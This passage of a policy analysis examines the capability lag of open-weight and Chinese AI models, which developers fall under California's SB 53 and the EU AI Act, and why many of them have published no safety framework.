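Epoch also gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder toward the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

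The estimated gap can vary greatly with the choice of benchmarks. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives much more weight to short coding and software-agent tasks. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) also used the Artificial Analysis index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Moonshot's own release of Kimi K3 reported 35 benchmarks, none of them on biology, chemistry or cyberattacks.

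The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made it look level with models about two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
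|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions, public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract visual puzzles, mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language, private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

Firms below the lines score close to the leading models on tests whose questions are public, but far behind on tests whose questions are not. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 has more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

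Private tests have problems too. Outsiders can't re-run them, and researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies whose copies may perform worse. *How far behind are open models* warns of this hosting problem and estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI avoided the problem by running the weights on its own cloud servers and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Its eight-month estimate is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's two-month estimate, though others need to confirm a US agency's tests of a Chinese rival.

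Later estimates of the lag are mostly six to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to a model from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that in September open models were about seven months behind the leading models on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The followers' models are still capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still choosing GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly for its speed.

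All these figures compare open models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. Nobody seems to have measured how far models below a compute line lag behind those above it, which is what a legislator would want to know. Many open or Chinese models are below the lines, but not all of them. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it above the European line, and Kimi K3 is probably above that line too.

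### Closeness in dangerous abilities

SB 53 is about catastrophic harm, and a high score on a general index is weak evidence that a model could cause it. Cyberattacks are the one area where governments have published direct comparisons. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

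The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

The upper figure comes from a test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such networks and because poor long-term planning may stop a model that knows enough about hacking.

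AISI warns that its results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. It also declines to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Tests of Kimi K3 soon supported that caution. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a public ranking for building web pages. A week after the model's release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a very different result on cyber capabilities.

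| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The strongest American models completed the whole network attack in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3 in 1. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but a score of zero against 20 is hard to attribute to chance. One possible reason for the gap is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. Leading companies block many advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers might see few good examples. This explanation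 is a guess, and the accusation is so far unproven.

A model that lags behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 succeeded once in the simulation, which means that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can sometimes have a model take over a small, badly defended network without help. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

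In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet sent to users to build working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch's cyber index put the model six to seven months behind the leaders that month. An attacker doesn't need the best model if a less capable one is enough, and nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public.

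The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not test whether the answers were correct. So no published result establishes how close any follower is to the leading models in helping someone make a biological weapon. If the lag in biology resembled the one in cyberattacks, a dangerous ability that first appeared above 10^26 could reach models below the line within a year. That resemblance is an assumption, and AISI's warning applies to it.

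### Three reasons for being outside the duty

The American state laws don't cover companies whose training compute or revenue is too low, but they make no exception for foreign companies. California would require a Beijing company above both thresholds to publish a safety framework, though the state might have no practical way to enforce this. The table shows whether compute, revenue or location is the reason each developer falls outside the laws in practice.

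| Developer | Too little compute (10^26)? | Too little revenue ($500 million)? | Out of practical reach of a US state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Probably | Yes | Largely |
| Z.ai | Yes for GLM-4.7, unknown for GLM-5.3 | Yes, $105 million in 2025 | Largely |
| DeepSeek | Yes for V3.2, unknown for V4 Pro | Unknown | Largely |
| Xiaomi | Unknown | No | Largely |
| Alibaba | Probably, for Qwen3-Max | No | Partly; its shares trade in New York |
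| Mistral | Unknown for Mistral Large 4 | Unknown | Less so; it sells openly in the West |
| OpenAI | Probably not, because of GPT-4.5 | No | No |
| xAI | Probably not | No | No |

Moonshot's compute and revenue are each low enough to keep it outside the laws. NDTV, citing Bloomberg, puts its annual recurring revenue at about $300 million in June 2026, up from $200 million in April. If revenue grew at that rate throughout 2026, the year's total would be about $420 million. So even if Moonshot began a training run above 10^26 operations tomorrow, it would probably not be required to have a framework in 2027.

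Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. At that rate it would pass $500 million in 2028, so California could first require a framework from the company on January 1, 2029. Investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could easily afford a training run above 10^26 operations before then.

Alibaba and Xiaomi each take in tens of billions of dollars a year from other businesses, so only the compute threshold keeps them from being covered. One sufficiently large training run would make either a large frontier developer. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its revenue is private and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count under the affiliate rule.

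Enforcement against a firm with no American office would be slow at best. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company had enough dealings with California, which is easier if it sells access there than if it only posts weights online. Then the state would have to collect the penalty, at most $1 million per violation, from abroad. It couldn't pursue an American cloud company that hosts the weights instead, since hosting a model doesn't make it the developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk also don't cover open models so far.

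Whether a law applies to a developer matters most in Europe, where revenue is irrelevant and the compute line, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower. If Kimi K3 is above that line and Moonshot offers it in the EU, Moonshot must meet the full set of risk-management duties. Mistral's case is simpler because it is based in Paris and has signed the Code of Practice. Epoch AI estimates that its older Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train.

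There is some evidence that Chinese companies don't yet treat the Act as binding. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched for the training-data summaries that the Act requires and found 39, only one of them from a Chinese provider, MiniMax (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab may have missed some summaries because they are hard to find, and others aren't due because models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2027. A new model such as Kimi K3 should have no such grace period. Even if the Commission restricted the model on the EU market, people would still have the copies of the weights they had already downloaded.

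## Does being outside the law explain missing frameworks?

Moonshot, DeepSeek and the heavily funded new laboratories all appear to fall outside California's requirement to publish a safety framework, and none is known to have published one. The lack of a legal duty can be only part of the explanation, because twelve other companies published frameworks before any of these laws applied, including a few that SB 53 probably still doesn't cover.

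### What an exemption might do

The simplest possible explanation is that companies don't write a safety framework unless the law requires one. Writing one takes time from people who understand both the models and the harms they could cause, and a young lab usually wants those people doing research. If this were the full explanation, exempt companies would have no frameworks, and each would publish one soon after a law covered it.

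A company might also write a framework and not publish it. Journalists, customers and regulators can judge a company against its public promises, so a developer that expects to pass $500 million in revenue may prefer to wait to publish until January 1 of the year after it does. Outsiders can't distinguish a company with a finished draft from one that has never thought about the subject.

Exempt companies may also have reasons to publish a framework. California gives no grace period, so a developer that expects to cross the state's thresholds has a reason to publish its first framework early. Brookings expects safety practices of this kind to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, which could lead start-ups to adopt them without a legal duty. Venture investors are divided. Some worry about the cost to the companies they back, while others see good governance as a sign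 of long-term stability.

Finally, a company could keep its revenue or training compute low to stay outside the law. The law would then have changed the company's behaviour without producing a framework.

### Who has published a framework

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none and two partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. That leaves twelve of the twenty signatories, which matches the number of published frameworks, so every company on METR's list of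 publishers had signed the Seoul pledge.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, covers nine developers and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. It agrees with METR on the companies both cover and gives the date of each framework's latest version. The earliest dates below come partly from METR (2025), whose March edition already listed all twelve frameworks.

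| Developer | Signed the Seoul pledge | Published framework | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework | First policy September 2023; new versions of both in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework | By August 2024; version 2 on April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework | By August 2024; version 3.1 on April 17, 2026 |
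| Meta | Yes | Frontier AI Framework; Advanced AI Scaling Framework | By March 2025; second framework updated April 7, 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework | Draft by March 2025; updated August 20, 2025 |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Yes | One each | By March 2025 |
| Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere | Yes | One each | By March 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | Yes | Partial | By December 2025 |
| Z.ai, Mistral | Yes | None | As of June 2026 |
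| MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | None | As of December 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | None | As of June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI, Xiaomi | No | None known | Absent from METR's December 2025 list |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes, Discovery Loop | No | None known | Absent from METR's December 2025 list |

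The evidence is weakest for the six new laboratories in the bottom row. METR's list predates the founding of Discovery Loop and the first models from Thinking Machines and Reflection, so one of them could have published a framework since. The row for the four signatories without a framework may also be out of date.

### The two-by-two comparison

It is harder to tell which developers SB 53 binds than which have published safety frameworks. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also states that no current model exceeds 10^26 operations, which would mean the law covers nobody. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, counts three models above the thresholds, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. That count is probably out of date, because the paper's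 account of the act includes provisions from an earlier draft, such as a $10 million penalty.

The table below therefore gives each developer's probable position. The evidence is good for xAI, but the positions of Google and Meta are mostly inferred from the size of their recent models and budgets.

| | Has published a framework | No published framework known |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 probably requires one | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. All had one at least nine months before January 1, 2026, though xAI's was a draft. | None known |
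| SB 53 probably doesn't require one | Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere. All had one at least nine months before January 1, 2026. | Z.ai, Mistral, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and the six new laboratories |

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have frameworks and ample revenue, but their training compute is uncertain, so they could belong in either row of the left column. The table leaves out IBM and Samsung because their documents only partly qualify.

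All five developers that SB 53 probably binds have a framework, compared with four of the twenty that it probably doesn't. The law doesn't explain this difference, because all five had published at least a draft by March 2025, six months before Newsom signed it. METR counted twelve frameworks that March and twelve again in December, so the signing had not added any companies to its list.

The laws probably followed industry practice more than they shaped it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills and finds that modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law, while stricter ones failed. California took a document the leading companies already produced and made it compulsory for companies of about their size. Companies with the legal duty would therefore be much more likely to have the document, even if the duty had not persuaded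 any of them to write one.

The Seoul pledge explains the timing of the frameworks better than the expectation of a law does. Its signatories had promised to publish by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025. Developers' expectation of a law could still have mattered, since SB 1047 reached Newsom, who vetoed it, in 2024, the same year the EU AI Act entered into force.

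SB 53 has had a clearer effect on what the frameworks contain. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its older Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document uses the statute's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its four risk areas are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that every signatory to the EU's Code of Practice must consider. Anthropic seems to have written the document for both California and EU regulators. The older policy has no capability thresholds for cyberattacks.

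Legal duties haven't stopped companies from promising less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, because each developer decides how much to promise in its framework.

### Companies that publish without a duty

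The four probable volunteers differ a good deal. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, had about two dozen employees in 2024. Its framework lists the threats of cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that copy themselves, with biological weapons as a possible fourth. It also commits Magic to detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, sets capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The framework from Naver, South Korea's largest search company, covers loss of control and misuse but sets no capability thresholds.

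The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is a borderline case. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, most of which fall far short of a catastrophe, so it barely counts as a safety framework by SB 53's definition. METR also finds that it has no capability thresholds, one of the ten topics California requires. Without Cohere, only three exempt developers have published frameworks, and Naver's probably wouldn't cover all of California's required topics either.

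Some of them could have acted because they expected a law to cover them, but this explanation doesn't fit well. A small coding start-up had little reason in 2024 to expect a duty that California eventually limited to companies with $500 million in revenue. The explanation is more plausible for Naver, since South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and was preparing its own AI law.

Cohere is the company most likely to have written its framework because of commercial pressure, since corporate buyers care about insecure code and discriminatory output. Commercial pressure may also have influenced G42, because Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 under an agreement that included commitments on safe and responsible AI. Neither framework is proof that a customer or investor asked for it.

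Investors don't seem to have insisted on a framework elsewhere. The six new laboratories have raised about $15.5 billion between them, and none is known to have published one. Their backers may have asked for private assurances, which would help them judge their investment but would not help the public. Either way, the effect Brookings predicts has not yet appeared among the companies with the most investors to satisfy.

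Signing the Seoul pledge predicts publication better than any law does. Twelve of the twenty signatories published a full framework, while none of the ten non-signatories in the table is known to have done so. The pledge may not have caused all of this difference, because a company that already planned to publish had little to lose by signing. The pledge also had no means of enforcement. More than a year and a half after the summit, six signatories had published nothing and two had published a narrower document.

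### Companies with a duty and no document

No company that SB 53 requires to publish a framework is known to have failed to do so. The law covers few companies, and they were probably already under the most scrutiny before it existed. If any of them had not published a framework by January 1, 2026, the lapse would have been in the news within days.

Outsiders might not recognise a breach by a less prominent company. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is so uncertain that the true figure might exceed 10^26 operations. If one of Alibaba's models has crossed that threshold, California law requires Alibaba to publish a framework, which it hasn't done, and the table above lists the company in the wrong row. Xiaomi's position is similar.

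Europe better shows what happens when a duty covers dozens of companies. In August 2026 AIAL, the Dublin research group, found 39 of the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires and concluded that another 20 were missing, not counting models whose deadline is 2027. If all 39 were due, about a third of the required summaries did not exist or were too hard to find. AIAL graded 38 of the summaries and gave them a C on average for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

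Even a large company with lawyers and a published framework can leave a gap. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may not be a breach, because one summary can lawfully cover two models if one is built on the other.

This duty differs from California's. The European summary concerns copyright and data, follows an official template, and applies to models from companies of any size. A provider can complete it without addressing whether its model could help someone build a weapon. Still, the count shows that companies often don't publish what a law requires, especially companies that regulators and reporters watch less closely.

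Mistral, MiniMax and Thinking Machines have each published a training summary, which the law requires, but none is known to have published a safety framework, which no law requires of them. Mistral and MiniMax had promised a framework at Seoul. This is the best evidence that some companies lack frameworks because no law requires them, since comparing two documents from the same company rules out differences in size, home country and attitude to openness. But a framework is harder to write and reveals much more about a company's judgement, so a company might comply with the summary requirement and still resist a framework requirement.

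The Dublin researchers found neither document for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Xiaomi, so the European duty doesn't seem to have changed these companies' behaviour so far.

Mistral's entry may also be blank because the EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral signed, doesn't require full publication. The company may have given EU regulators a framework that it hasn't published.

### How much a published framework proves

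A published framework can also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve documents and found their commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%.

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, expert reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety framework. That is one step above Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework but got a D- because they have dedicated safety teams.

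Publishing a framework also doesn't establish that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) checked the five companies in the institute's previous index that had published frameworks. It recorded two frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' survey answers, and one as still in progress. The extent of implementation was unclear for the other two. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework now faces a penalty, but Magic or Cohere could abandon theirs without breaking the act.

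### Four rival explanations

The companies that haven't published frameworks have more in common than being outside the law, but each explanation below fits only some of them.

| Explanation | Fits | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | Discovery Loop and the other new laboratories | Magic, which published with about two dozen people; Alibaba, which has more than 100,000 and no framework |
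| No released model | Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs, Flapping Airplanes, Discovery Loop | Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Thinking Machines |
| Open-weight release | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Thinking Machines, Reflection | Meta, which wrote a framework while releasing its weights |
| Home-country law | The seven Chinese developers | Mistral, Inflection and most of the new laboratories |

Staff shortages explain less than they might seem to, because METR's *Published company policies* offers example frameworks that a small company could adapt, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier. But a company with 43 people could copy the text in an afternoon and still have nobody to run the tests it describes. Laboratories that take the commitments in a framework seriously might therefore be slower to publish one than those that don't.

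If a company worries mainly about misuse by customers, not having released a model is a reasonable excuse for having no safety framework. It is a poor excuse for Discovery Loop, because its agents work on its own models.

Open-weight developers have a more specific difficulty. All twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards, many of which depend on monitoring users or cutting off access, and a company that posts its weights can do neither. It would have to promise to test each model before release and withhold any that failed, which is a much harder promise to make when its strategy is to give models away. Meta has shown that an open-weight developer can write such a framework. Under its newer framework, the company states for each frontier system whether it plans internal use, limited access, a closed release or an open one.

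Home-country law is the explanation with the clearest pattern behind it. None of the seven Chinese companies in the table of developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax, 01.AI, Moonshot and Xiaomi) is known to have published a framework, though three had promised one at Seoul. China's rules on generative AI require companies to register algorithms and submit security assessments to the state, so a company that already reports privately to its own government gains little at home from publishing a framework.

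DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have also signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. The commitments include testing their models and assessing how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dismissed such commitments as generic. FLI attributes Z.ai's rating mostly to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative, though it also credits Z.ai with being more open than other Chinese developers.

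But Chinese law can't explain the missing frameworks at Mistral in Paris or Inflection in California. Inflection may have stopped needing one, since Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre, are both in Abu Dhabi and signed the same pledge, but only G42 published a framework.

There are too few cases to separate these explanations. The first table covers thirty developers, but being outside SB 53 and the four rival explanations make five yes-or-no factors, which can combine in 32 ways. Even an ideal spread of companies would leave about one per combination, and the actual spread is far worse. All seven Chinese developers are outside SB 53 in practice and have released open weights, so three of the explanations equally predict that they would lack frameworks. The five developers that the law probably binds are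 all American companies with large staffs and released products, and all five signed at Seoul.

The results also depend heavily on single companies. If Alibaba were above the compute threshold, the share of bound developers with a framework would fall from five of five to five of six. If Thinking Machines published a framework, the number of exempt developers with one would rise from four to five. The within-company comparison of Mistral, MiniMax and Thinking Machines suggests that the lack of a legal duty matters somewhat, but the rest of the evidence fits several other explanations about as well.

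### Staying under a line on purpose

Brookings reports a worry that the thresholds encourage companies to stay just below them. A company might hold its training compute just under 10^26 operations, or arrange its business to keep revenue under $500 million. No public evidence shows that any developer has done this. How likely it is depends on how burdensome a framework is and what a company would have to give up to avoid it.

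At the earlier illustrative cost of $5 million a year, a company earning a 20% profit on extra sales would need $25 million of them to pay for the framework. Only a company whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $525 million saves money by stopping at $500 million. Even that company would probably be foolish to stop, because investors pay for growth. If they value it at twenty times its revenue, turning away $25 million of sales lowers its value by $500 million.

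A company on course for $505 million in revenue could stay under SB 53's $500 million threshold by starting a large contract in January instead of December, which would put off its framework for a year. Splitting the business among subsidiaries wouldn't work, because the law counts affiliates' revenue together.

Staying below the compute line could cost much less. Suppose a company with billions in revenue and no frontier model yet plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Cutting the run by about a sixth, to just under 10^26, would save around $14 million at 2024 prices and keep the company outside the law, though its model would be slightly weaker. A company that planned 10^27 operations would have to cut 90% of them, which few serious competitors would accept. Deliberate avoidance is therefore most plausible for rich companies whose next model would only just cross the line, such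 as Alibaba, Xiaomi or Naver. A start-up with little revenue would escape only the light duties by trimming its run.

GPT-5 is the most prominent model that Epoch places just below 10^26 operations, but OpenAI probably didn't limit GPT-5's training compute to avoid regulation. OpenAI had probably already exceeded that threshold with GPT-4.5, and SB 53 wasn't law when OpenAI trained GPT-5.

A company that dislikes the duty to publish a framework can more easily publish a thin one than shrink to avoid the law. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to keep updating the framework and to build it on established standards, such as those of the US standards agency NIST. A company could borrow the standards, skip most of the effort and still score near the median of existing frameworks. Ignoring the law would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which may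 be less than the cost of a serious framework, depending on how a court counts violations. The incentive to stay under a law's threshold may grow in 2028, when Illinois starts to require yearly audits that a company can't satisfy with vague wording alone.

Companies sometimes stay small to avoid regulation, and this is especially well documented in France. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, establish a profit-sharing plan and file detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

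*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulges from about 46 employees, drops sharply between 49 and 50, and stays below the smooth pattern for larger firms. From this break, the paper estimates that the rules starting at 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. It puts the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely to offset the cost. Small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without having to follow the rules, while workers lost most.

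The French result applies only partly to AI developers. Garicano and colleagues distinguish a fixed cost, which a firm pays once it crosses the threshold, from a cost that rises with every worker. A fixed cost makes firms bunch just below the threshold and leaves a gap just above it. A cost per worker also makes every larger firm smaller than it would have been, and the French data fit that pattern. A safety framework is closer to a fixed cost, since a company with $6 billion in revenue needs much the same document as one with $600 million. The requirement should give companies at the threshold a reason to stay below it and have little effect on other companies.

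Staying small also costs a French manufacturer less than it would cost a fast-growing AI company. A manufacturer that stops at 49 employees gives up the profit from a few more workers. An AI company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2024, about tenfold in a year, would have to refuse most of its new customers to stay small.

Bunching among AI developers would also be very hard to detect. It was visible in the French data because many thousands of firms reported their headcount to the tax office. Detecting a similar bulge below 10^26 operations would require dozens of models with compute figures accurate to perhaps 10% or 20%, and most of Epoch's estimates are far rougher.
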